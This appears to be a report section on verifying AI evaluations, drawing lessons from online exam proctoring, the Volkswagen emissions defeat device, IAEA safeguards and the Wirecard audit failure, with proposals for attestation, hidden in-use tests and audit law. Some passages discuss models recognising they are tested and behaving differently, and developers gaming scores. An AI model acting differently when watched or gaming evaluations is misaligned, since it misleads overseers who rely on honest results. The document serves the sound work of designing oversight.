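During the COVID-19 pandemic, many universities and licensing boards let candidates sit exams at home under online proctoring, in which software on the candidate's own computer does much of the supervision. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg et al., 2022) examined four such programs. Over 93% of the US law schools surveyed used one of the four, as did every state that held its bar exam (the licensing exam for lawyers) remotely. Online proctoring relies on three kinds of control.

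| Control | In an exam | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Software matches the candidate's face with a photograph at the start and again during the exam | Hash of the weights |
| Room and network | The candidate films the room, a webcam and microphone record the exam, and the program blocks the internet | Isolated container and a gateway's log |
| Device | The program closes other applications and looks for signs that it is running inside a simulated computer | Attestation of the software that loaded |

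Face matching is error-prone. Examplify, the most widely used of the four programs, relies on a free face-matching model. Across four sets of photographs, this model failed to recognise the right person 11.5% of the time on average. Another model failed only 2–4% of the time but accepted the wrong person in 42–83% of comparisons. AI evaluators have an easier job, because they can identify a file by its hash without having to trade one kind of error for the other.

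Inspecting the device is harder because a student has full control of the laptop, including the program that inspects it, and can get around any check with enough time and skill. Burgess and colleagues found ways around all the anti-cheating measures in the four programs. They suggest that an enclave on the student's computer might help, but note that Intel was dropping enclaves from its consumer chips after repeated security problems. An AI developer has just as much control over its own servers, and can afford to physically attack the enclaves in them.

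### The University of Twente's trial of Proctorio

Measuring how much cheating a proctoring system detects requires knowing who cheated. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) had 30 computer science students sit a mock exam for *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*. They told six to cheat by methods of their own choice, five to act nervously and 19 to behave normally. Proctorio, a browser extension, monitored video, sound and typing, and gave each student a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Staff who did not know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings.

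Proctorio flagged none of the 30 students, including the six who cheated. The reviewers caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student. Bergmans and colleagues, who knew which students had cheated, then adjusted Proctorio's settings for each cheat in turn, trying to place that student in the most suspicious fifth of the group. No settings worked for three of the six, so the software had probably not collected the evidence it needed.

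Six cheats are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A system that caught 39% of such cheats would miss all six about one time in twenty. The students were also volunteers with nothing at stake, had more technical skill than most, and could plan together. Bergmans and colleagues asked them to focus on technical methods. A Proctorio spokesperson referred Motherboard to three other studies with larger and more varied samples. These are fair objections to applying the result to ordinary students, but they matter less for AI evaluation, where the potential cheats are professional engineers who work together.

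Proctoring may still deter casual cheating. Bergmans and colleagues cite a study by Dendir and Maxwell in which scores in two online courses fell by 10–20% after webcam proctoring began. In another study, by Hylton and colleagues, students without proctoring scored only 3% higher, a difference the researchers attributed to the anxiety of being watched. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19*, which examines grades in a Dutch economics programme, finds no convincing evidence that online proctoring led to more cheating than in-person supervision.

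Bergmans and colleagues compare proctoring to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. AI evaluators should not count on this effect, since a developer's engineers can study the checks and find their gaps.

### Undercover candidates and planted alarms

In-person proctors also miss a lot of cheating. The exam security company Caveon sends undercover candidates into real exams at the organisers' request. Its *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) reports that these candidates sat more than 100 exams and that proctors missed over 90% of the planned violations, both online and in test centres. Caveon sells an alternative to proctoring, so it benefits from a high figure.

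In the test centres, 52% of the undercover candidates got at least one phone into the exam room. Of these, 85% photographed questions, and proctors caught only 18%, always after the candidate had taken the photographs, which was too late to keep the questions secret. An AI evaluator with a private test set should therefore block every route by which data could leave the test machine, rather than rely on an inspector to notice a leak.

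Human reviewers can also trust software too much. Duolingo's online English test uses a program that flags typing that looks like copying, and a proctor then checks the recording. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) planted false alarms in sessions that had already passed every check. Proctors rejected only 50% of these alarms. Duolingo then told proctors not to uphold an alarm unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video, and in a second experiment they rejected 71%.

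The program wrongly flags about 1% of honest candidates, or 1,000 out of 100,000. Proctors would uphold about 500 of those flags under the old guidelines and 290 under the new ones. But under the new guidelines proctors also dismissed more of the program's real alarms (13%, up from 9%), and some of the dismissed alarms were presumably correct. A reviewer who starts from the software's verdict does not provide an independent check. The Twente trial had the same problem, because reviewers only spot-checked recordings with low suspicion scores.

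### False accusations and privacy

California held its bar exam online in October 2020. Of the 8,920 people who completed it, the software flagged 3,190, and the state bar sent 432 of them violation notices, according to ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*. The state bar upheld 47 of the notices, or about 1.5% of the people flagged, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test*. Some of the others may have cheated, since the bar required clear and convincing evidence, but it accused hundreds of people and later withdrew the accusations. New York had 5,150 remote candidates and investigated 13. States set their own rules for what counted as a violation, which probably explains much of the difference.

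False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) reports that, among about 357 students at the University of Louisville, those with darker skin received an average of 6.07 flags per exam and those with lighter skin 1.19. Duolingo's proctors at first rejected 68% of the planted alarms about Western candidates but only 18% of those about Chinese candidates, though each group had at most 30 people. Honest AI developers with unusual chips or software face a similar risk when an auditor reruns their computations.

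Some remote exam controls intrude on students' homes. In 2022 a US federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches when a proctor made him scan his bedroom with a camera, according to ABA Journal's *University that scanned student's room during remote test violated Fourth Amendment*. AI developers worry about trade secrets instead, and they can negotiate a contract to protect them before the test, which students rarely have the bargaining power to do.

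Several exam organisations have gone back to controlling the exam room themselves. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) holds its scheduled exams in centres from March 2026, except in countries without one, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. Its chief executive told reporters that cheating methods were outpacing the safeguards, according to Accounting Today's *ACCA to end remote testing*. The LSAT, the main US law school admission test, made a similar change from August 2026. Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* reports that remote candidates were about 40% of the total but accounted for most of the scores held back for security reasons.

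If Caveon's figures are right, test centres are not much better at spotting notes and phones than those who supervise exams taken at home. Their advantage is that the organiser owns the computer and decides who enters the room. Of Caveon's undercover candidates who took the exam at home, 60% finished it with another person present. The AI contests that run entrants' models on the organiser's machines have the same advantage as test centres.

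### How a model differs from a candidate

Exam controls cover a smaller share of the ways to cheat in an AI evaluation than in an exam. A student sits an exam once and gives one set of answers, but a developer can run many copies of a model, or test many versions in private as Meta did before releasing Llama 4, and submit only the best result.

A licence also stays with the person who passed the exam, but a company can replace a model the day after its test. The identity check therefore has to continue as long as the company advertises the score.

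On the other hand, because model weights can be copied, suspicions should be easier to settle and false accusations easier to correct in AI evaluation than in exams. An auditor who doubts a result and still has access to the model can restore the same weights and ask new questions of similar difficulty. The model will have no memory of the first test, whereas a student who resits an exam has had time to study and may be more nervous.

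Trials like the ones at Twente and Duolingo would work well for AI evaluations. An evaluator could have a separate team slip outside help into some test runs, plant false alarms in others, and count how many of each the auditors judge correctly. The trial should be larger than Twente's. If auditors caught 54 of 60 planted cheats, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 80% and 95%.

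### A laboratory test that the car recognised

Exam controls try to keep help out of the test. They would not have caught Volkswagen, whose cars passed their emissions tests without any outside help. US regulators certified new cars mainly on the basis of laboratory tests, in which a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, Volkswagen's four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that circumvented the limits. (CARB is California's air quality regulator, and the EPA is the federal one.)

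Volkswagen's software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emissions controls fully on for the test and weakened them in normal driving. Regulators call such software a defeat device. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

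The laboratory records correctly showed that the right car had followed the right pattern of speeds and that its exhaust had been clean. Attestation would have changed nothing, because the car ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so the hashes would have matched.

### The West Virginia road tests

The fraud came to light through a small study. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, wrote in his slides that the university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, and that "serendipity played a major role".

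For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put a portable emissions laboratory in each car and drove it on five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the standard laboratory test, which had a limit of 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The study did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

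| Car | Laboratory result | Road results |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km, 51% of the limit | 15–35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km, 37% of the limit | 5–20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on a hilly route |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues ruled out several innocent explanations. They found no fault codes in the cars and compared the portable instruments with the laboratory's on car B. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. Car A emitted more while its soot filter was cleaning itself, but the increase of 19–90% was far too small to explain the gap.

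The choice of route also affected the results. Car B averaged six times the limit over a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches of highway with cruise control on, so a test under only those conditions would have missed the excess emissions.

The discrepancy still had to be explained, and another 16 months passed before the regulators announced the violation. Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update, but emissions were still high in California's follow-up tests. The company admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015, after the regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. By then it had installed the devices in nearly half a million US cars, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). Epoch AI's own test of o3 exposed a discrepancy in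 much the same way, but nobody could make approval of the model conditional on an explanation from OpenAI.

### On-road and in-use checks

A road test works because it measures emissions a second time, under conditions the carmaker did not choose. If a car's software cannot distinguish a researcher's drive from any other, the carmaker can pass only by keeping emissions low for every driver, which the law already requires.

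European officials had begun to act before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Nearly all the organisations that supplied its European data belonged to a working group that was already drafting on-road tests. Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test with portable instruments. At first, they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Makers can still prepare a car for this approval test, so since September 2020, EU rules have also required national authorities to check cars already on the market.

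A week after the Volkswagen notice, the US EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). These measures may not have found every device, since ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered defeat devices as an open question in a plan for collecting more road data.

Makers can tune a car to suit a narrow test without installing software that recognises the test, so higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not always mean fraud. Diesel cars that met the limits in the laboratory emitted 2.3 times the limit in real use on average, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *New study quantifies global health environmental impacts*. An auditor therefore needs to know how large the gap usually is before treating it as evidence of cheating.

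### A road test for an AI model

For an AI model, the road is the service that customers use. A check could measure how often a coding model says it has fixed a bug that is still there:

1. The auditor writes 2,000 new tasks that look like customers' requests and divides them at random into two halves.
2. The model does one half in the official, attested evaluation.
3. The auditor sends the other half through ordinary paid accounts, at times the developer cannot predict, with the same tools and settings.
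4. The auditor compares the two rates and repeats the check after the developer updates the service.

Because tasks are assigned at random, a large difference must come from the conditions or the model, not the tasks. If the model made false claims on 2% of the official tasks and 6% of the others, the gap would be more than four times its standard error. The auditor could then ask the developer for an explanation.

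The comparison with cars fails in several ways. The West Virginia researchers had the whole car, but a closed model stays on the developer's servers. The developer sees every request, may recognise the auditor's accounts and can change the model overnight. Open models are more like cars, because an auditor can keep a copy.

A car's software can detect an emissions test from clues such as a steering wheel that doesn't move. A language model has many more clues that it is being tested, because it also reads the task itself. Test results are also harder to compare for models. Nitrogen oxides can be measured in grams both in a laboratory and on the road, but a score on realistic office tasks may not measure the same ability as a benchmark. Dividing the tasks at random solves this problem only for tests that can pass as ordinary work.

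Rare behaviour is also hard to detect. A diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides all the time, so a few trips were enough to measure them. If a model did something harmful in one request out of 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Ordinary accounts are also a poor way to test for dangerous abilities, because the developer's filters should block the requests.

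In-use checks come after release. Volkswagen's diesels had been on the road for years before anyone found the software. A check on a public service would come too late if releasing the model were itself dangerous. An evaluator with earlier access could mix test tasks into the work that the developer's staff give the model. This would make the test harder for the model to recognise, but the developer would have to cooperate and would know about it.

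## Lessons from nuclear safeguards and financial audit

Like AI auditors, nuclear inspectors and financial auditors check declarations by a party that owns everything they need to examine and has a right to keep much of it secret. Car testing is less similar because anyone can buy a car and drive it with instruments on board.

### How nuclear inspectors check a state's accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations and fuel plants to bombs. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency, whose inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself. The agency also sets numerical goals for how much diverted material it aims to detect and how soon. The quantity goal is based on a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make a bomb, allowing for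 losses during production. The time goal depends on how quickly the material could be turned into a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

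AI evaluation has no agreed numbers of this kind. An evaluator might aim, for example, to detect a five-point exaggeration with 95% probability before a model goes on sale, and then choose checks that can achieve it.

At each plant, the accounts yield a figure for material unaccounted for:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

A plant's material balance is rarely zero, because every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1% for plants that separate plutonium, which comes to 80 kg at a plant that separates eight tonnes a year. If the agency tolerates false alarms 5% of the time, it has a 95% chance of detecting a loss only when the loss reaches about 3.3 times the standard error, or 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. A yearly balance therefore falls far short of the agency's detection goal, for the same reason that accounting for a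 data centre's compute can't reveal a few undeclared runs. Large plants draw up the balance much more often, and the agency also uses other sources of evidence.

Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. The IAEA's traditional metal seal has random scratches on its inner surface, which the agency photographs before use. An inspector closes the seal around a wire on a container and later cuts it off so that staff at headquarters can compare the scratches with the photograph. If the seal is intact, nobody has to measure the contents again. Cameras in tamper-evident housings record places that a seal can't close, such as pools of spent fuel, and digitally sign their images. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors measure the material again.

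Inspectors don't measure every container. If a store holds *N* containers and a state would have to empty *d* of them to get a significant quantity, the inspectors measure

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)),

where β is the probability of missing the diversion. With 200 containers of 2 kg of plutonium each, the state would have to empty four. To keep the risk of missing all four at 10%, the inspectors measure 88.

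The state could instead take 40 grams from every container, which also adds up to 8 kg. Quick instruments would miss a 2% shortfall, so inspectors check many containers with them and also send samples from a few to a laboratory. An evaluator who reruns transcripts needs a similar mix. A fabricated transcript is like an empty container, and an ordinary rerun would expose it. Running every question at slightly higher numerical precision than stated is more like taking 40 grams from each container, and detecting it takes a few long, careful reruns on matching chips.

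### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq accepted IAEA safeguards in 1972. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Part of it had been at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

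Iraq's declaration had been largely correct about the material it listed but far from complete, and the old system had concentrated on correctness. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. Under it, a state also reports on nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect microscopic particles left by enrichment, which a laboratory can find years later. The state may protect commercial secrets during a visit, such as by covering a control panel, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

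A signed evaluation record has the same limitation as Iraq's accounts, because it can describe one run correctly and omit nineteen others. To judge completeness, an auditor needs evidence that the developer didn't choose to supply. Some of this evidence already exists. Researchers got Baidu's base model to write out benchmark questions, which revealed earlier activity that no record of the test run would contain, much as particles collected on a cloth do for nuclear inspectors. Staff interviews and invoices for rented chips could serve the same purpose.

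More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but no state has to accept one, and Iran stopped applying its own in 2021. The IAEA also can't force its way into a building. In 1992 its analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused access to two waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Although the measurements had worked well, the IAEA could only report the case to the Security Council.

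### A measuring device that neither side trusts

If two nuclear powers agree to dismantle warheads, each wants its inspectors to confirm that the other's containers hold real ones. A detailed radiation measurement could show this, but it would also reveal the weapon's design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a closed device that takes the measurement, compares it with a threshold or a stored pattern, and shows only a green or red light.

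The host has to be sure that the device doesn't store or transmit secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that it doesn't show green for everything. The inspector worries about a hidden switch if the host builds the device, and the host worries about hidden memory if the inspector does. An enclave that a developer builds or hosts raises the same two concerns, with the developer as the host and the evaluator as the inspector. In the 2026 Gemini pilot, Google was much like a host that builds and operates the device itself.

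Arms control researchers have worked on several remedies:

- Random choice. The two sides design the device together and make ten copies. The inspector picks one for use and takes the other nine home to dismantle. A host that has rigged one copy succeeds one time in ten, provided that dismantling would reveal the fault. Afterwards the used copy stays with the host, because it may contain secrets, so both sides have to guard it from the moment of choice.
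- Old, simple parts. Researchers at Princeton built a detector around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with a few thousand transistors. Nobody could have planted a fault in it with warhead inspections in mind, and experts can examine the whole design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors.
- Known objects. Both sides check that the device shows green and red correctly for harmless test sources before and after the real measurement.
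- Measurements that never contain the secret.

The last idea is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which a group around Princeton's Alexander Glaser described in 2014. Neutrons pass through the object and reach a grid of detectors. The host knows that a genuine warhead would give *tᵢ* counts at position *i*, and secretly loads that detector with *N* − *tᵢ* counts beforehand. If the inspected object gives *wᵢ* counts, the detector ends up at

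*N* − *tᵢ* + *wᵢ*.

For a genuine warhead, every detector reads about *N*, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. A host with a fake could load the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set goes behind a reference warhead and which goes behind the object being inspected. If the sets don match, the inspector has a one-in-two chance of catching the host in each round, so a cheating host would pass ten rounds about once in a thousand attempts. The inspector still has to trust the reference warhead, just as an auditor who compares hashes has to trust the list of expected values.

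No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that a state has dismantled warheads. The ideas apply to enclaves, but less well. An auditor could choose the test server at random from ten, to guard against a developer that had tampered with one machine. But dismantling the other nine would reveal little about chips as complex as an H100, so the auditor would still have to trust the chip maker. Limiting the output is easier than checking the hardware. A score with one decimal place carries about ten bits of information, far too little to leak a model's weights. The evaluators in the Gemini pilot received the full responses, which carry far more information.

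### Bank confirmations, sampling and liability

A company's accounts are also a declaration about things that outsiders can't see. An auditor checks a bank balance by asking the bank to confirm it. The auditor chooses which balances to confirm, finds the bank's address independently, and sends the request and receives the reply directly. Auditing standards require this control because a client that handled the letters could forge them.

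For long lists of items, auditors sample, and many give each euro an equal chance of selection instead of each item. For receivables of €100 million and a tolerable error of €5 million, the sample size is

3 × 100 / 5 = 60,

where 3 is the factor for 95% confidence if the auditor finds no errors. Any balance above €1.67 million is certain to be in the sample. Auditors also test in the direction in which the client has a reason to lie. They look for assets that don't exist and debts that the books leave out. An evaluator could save work in the same way. When a developer advertises a high score, only the answers marked right can have inflated it, so those are the ones to rerun. In a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score helps the developer, the evaluator should start with the failures.

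Investors can sue an auditor who carelessly approves false accounts, and regulators can fine the firm or restrict its business. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved the books of the energy company Enron. In response to Enron and similar scandals, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms, banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years.

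### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. Its books showed much of its cash in accounts that trustees held for it in Asia. The accounting firm EY approved those books for about a decade. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large balances there, relying instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

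By then the money was supposedly in two Philippine banks. When EY asked them in 2020, they replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a client. EY refused to sign the accounts, and a week later Wirecard filed for insolvency. The missing €1.9 billion was about a quarter of its balance sheet, too large a sum for any sampling plan to overlook. EY had examined evidence for the money, but that evidence came through Wirecard and a trustee Wirecard had hired.

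An AI auditor can make the same mistake even when the cryptography is sound. It might take the released model's hash from the developer's website, accept a verdict from a verification service that the developer runs, or read logs that the developer exported. In each case the auditor relies on the developer for evidence, as Wirecard's auditor relied on the trustee. A chip maker's certificate is closer to a letter from the bank, but only if the auditor gets it from the chip maker and checks the signature itself.

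Oversight of Wirecard was weak as well. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator responded to press reports of fraud by banning bets against the company's shares and filing a criminal complaint against journalists. The country's audit watchdog fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. The fine was tiny compared with the missing money, although the ban on new clients probably cost EY more than the fine did.

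### Who lets evaluators in and who pays them

| | Nuclear safeguards | Financial audit | AI evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Treaty | Company law | Mostly contracts with the developer |
| Who pays | The IAEA's member states | The audited company | Donors, developers or both |
| Outside evidence | Surface samples, satellite images | Banks, customers, suppliers | The public service, chip makers' certificates |
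| What follows a refusal | A report to the IAEA's board, and possibly the Security Council | The auditor withholds approval | Usually only bad publicity |

Leading developers have recently given outside evaluators considerably more access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, received company computers, office space and internal tools at Anthropic. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Anthropic has three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator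 at this one. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

OpenAI is giving its four embedded assessors far more access than a signed test record would. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own evaluations. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but the firm will also publish its findings.

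Evaluators without such arrangements get very little time. SecureBio disclosed that it received four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, instead of the agreed five (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

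Evaluators' funding and business ties are a further complication. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but acknowledges that free use of their products and work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The consulting firm Accenture has evaluators inside Anthropic while another part of its business promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. US law passed after Enron forbids many such combinations in financial audits. AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini in the 2026 pilot, depends largely on donors. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that by January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, to pay 14 staff for two years. By comparison, the IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on safeguards.

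### AVERI's assurance levels and the OpenMined agreement

AVERI's main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, would have auditors state how much they had to take on trust. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company supplies. At level 2, which the paper recommends soon for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

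In a conversation about these levels, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making evaluations deception-proof, and describe the top level as treaty-grade verification. Attestation could supply part of the evidence for that level. An attested test alone would not move a company from level 1 to level 4, because the higher levels also cover staff, security and decisions, which enclaves do not record.

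The paper borrows several rules from financial audit. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. The paper also proposes that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. That would suit fast-changing AI products better than an annual certificate. The paper is less definite about payment, but calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

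The US government has begun to support the technical side. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, signed a research agreement with OpenMined, whose software handled the Gemini pilot. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two organisations will study ways to run evaluations when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards, but the agreement gives the centre no power to demand a test.

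### The September 2026 pledge

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a one-page accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* quotes the text as saying that it may later make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* points out that it has no legal weight. It was still a notable change for an administration whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

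The accord does not specify who chooses the auditors, what standards they apply or what happens to a company that breaks its commitments, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define independence, so a firm that helped design a company's controls could later assess them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but financial regulators also concluded long ago that auditors should not assess controls they helped design.

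In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Companies' earlier pledges to the White House had mixed results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments from 2023. Scores varied widely, with OpenAI highest at 83%. They reflect only what companies disclosed, so some companies may have done more than their scores show.

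### Law in the EU and the US states

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, *Article 92* of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and to request access, including to source code. It can do so when a company's written answers are insufficient or when the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a model, but its first choice is informal dialogue (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

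Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to use qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access. They are exempt if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). A developer that offers four days and poor terms might find few evaluators willing to accept.

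The US government's framework for vetting models before release is voluntary, and the White House said in August that it would not publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The states have gone further than the federal government.

| State law | Outside check | Penalty or status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, signed July 2026 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
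| California SB 53 and New York's law | No audit | Civil penalties in California; both require safety reporting |
| California SB 813 | Framework for approved verification organisations | Voluntary, from January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Public register of AI auditors | Unregistered auditors may not offer AI audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | None yet | A commission is to recommend a licensing law |

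*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the main difference between Illinois's law and earlier AI safety laws. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the law, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

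Commitments would be useful under those restrictions, because an auditor who is not allowed to copy a file could keep a commitment to it and later confirm whether a regulator was looking at the same file.

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the law's own requirements, such as following a published safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to repeat any test. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A false claim that a model had failed a bioweapons test could break that rule, but an inflated mathematics score normally would not. The law penalizes developers but not careless auditors.

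### Can attestation replace access?

Some researchers hope that technical evidence will make intrusive access unnecessary. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* gives the example of an evaluator that needs to know which version of a model it tested, when the developer may not want to describe that version. An arbitrary identifier would be enough for the evaluator and would disclose nothing about the model. A commitment to the weights is such an identifier, and an enclave could check it without outsiders seeing the architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. Arms control suggests that limiting disclosure also matters politically, since states have accepted inspections partly because the rules restricted what inspectors could learn.

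On the opposing view, attestation is worth little without legal powers and penalties. A developer can decline to produce a signed record, or produce one only when it likes the score. Inspectors in North Korea had excellent evidence and still could not get into two buildings. Fines also have to be large enough to deter cheating. If cheating has a 90% chance of detection, a $1 million fine outweighs a gain of up to $900,000, which is a small sum for the release of a major model. At the same detection rate, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would outweigh a gain of up to $270 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to both figures.

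The hopeful view is right about claims that a developer has already made and wants others to believe, because a signed record can replace much of the access an auditor would otherwise need. Signed records don't help with tests the developer never reported. The sceptics have the better case there, because somebody has to be able to demand documents, question staff and punish false answers. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to register safety tests, commit to the weights beforehand and keep signed records of every run. It could also treat a missing record the way nuclear inspectors treat a broken seal, as a reason to go in and measure again.
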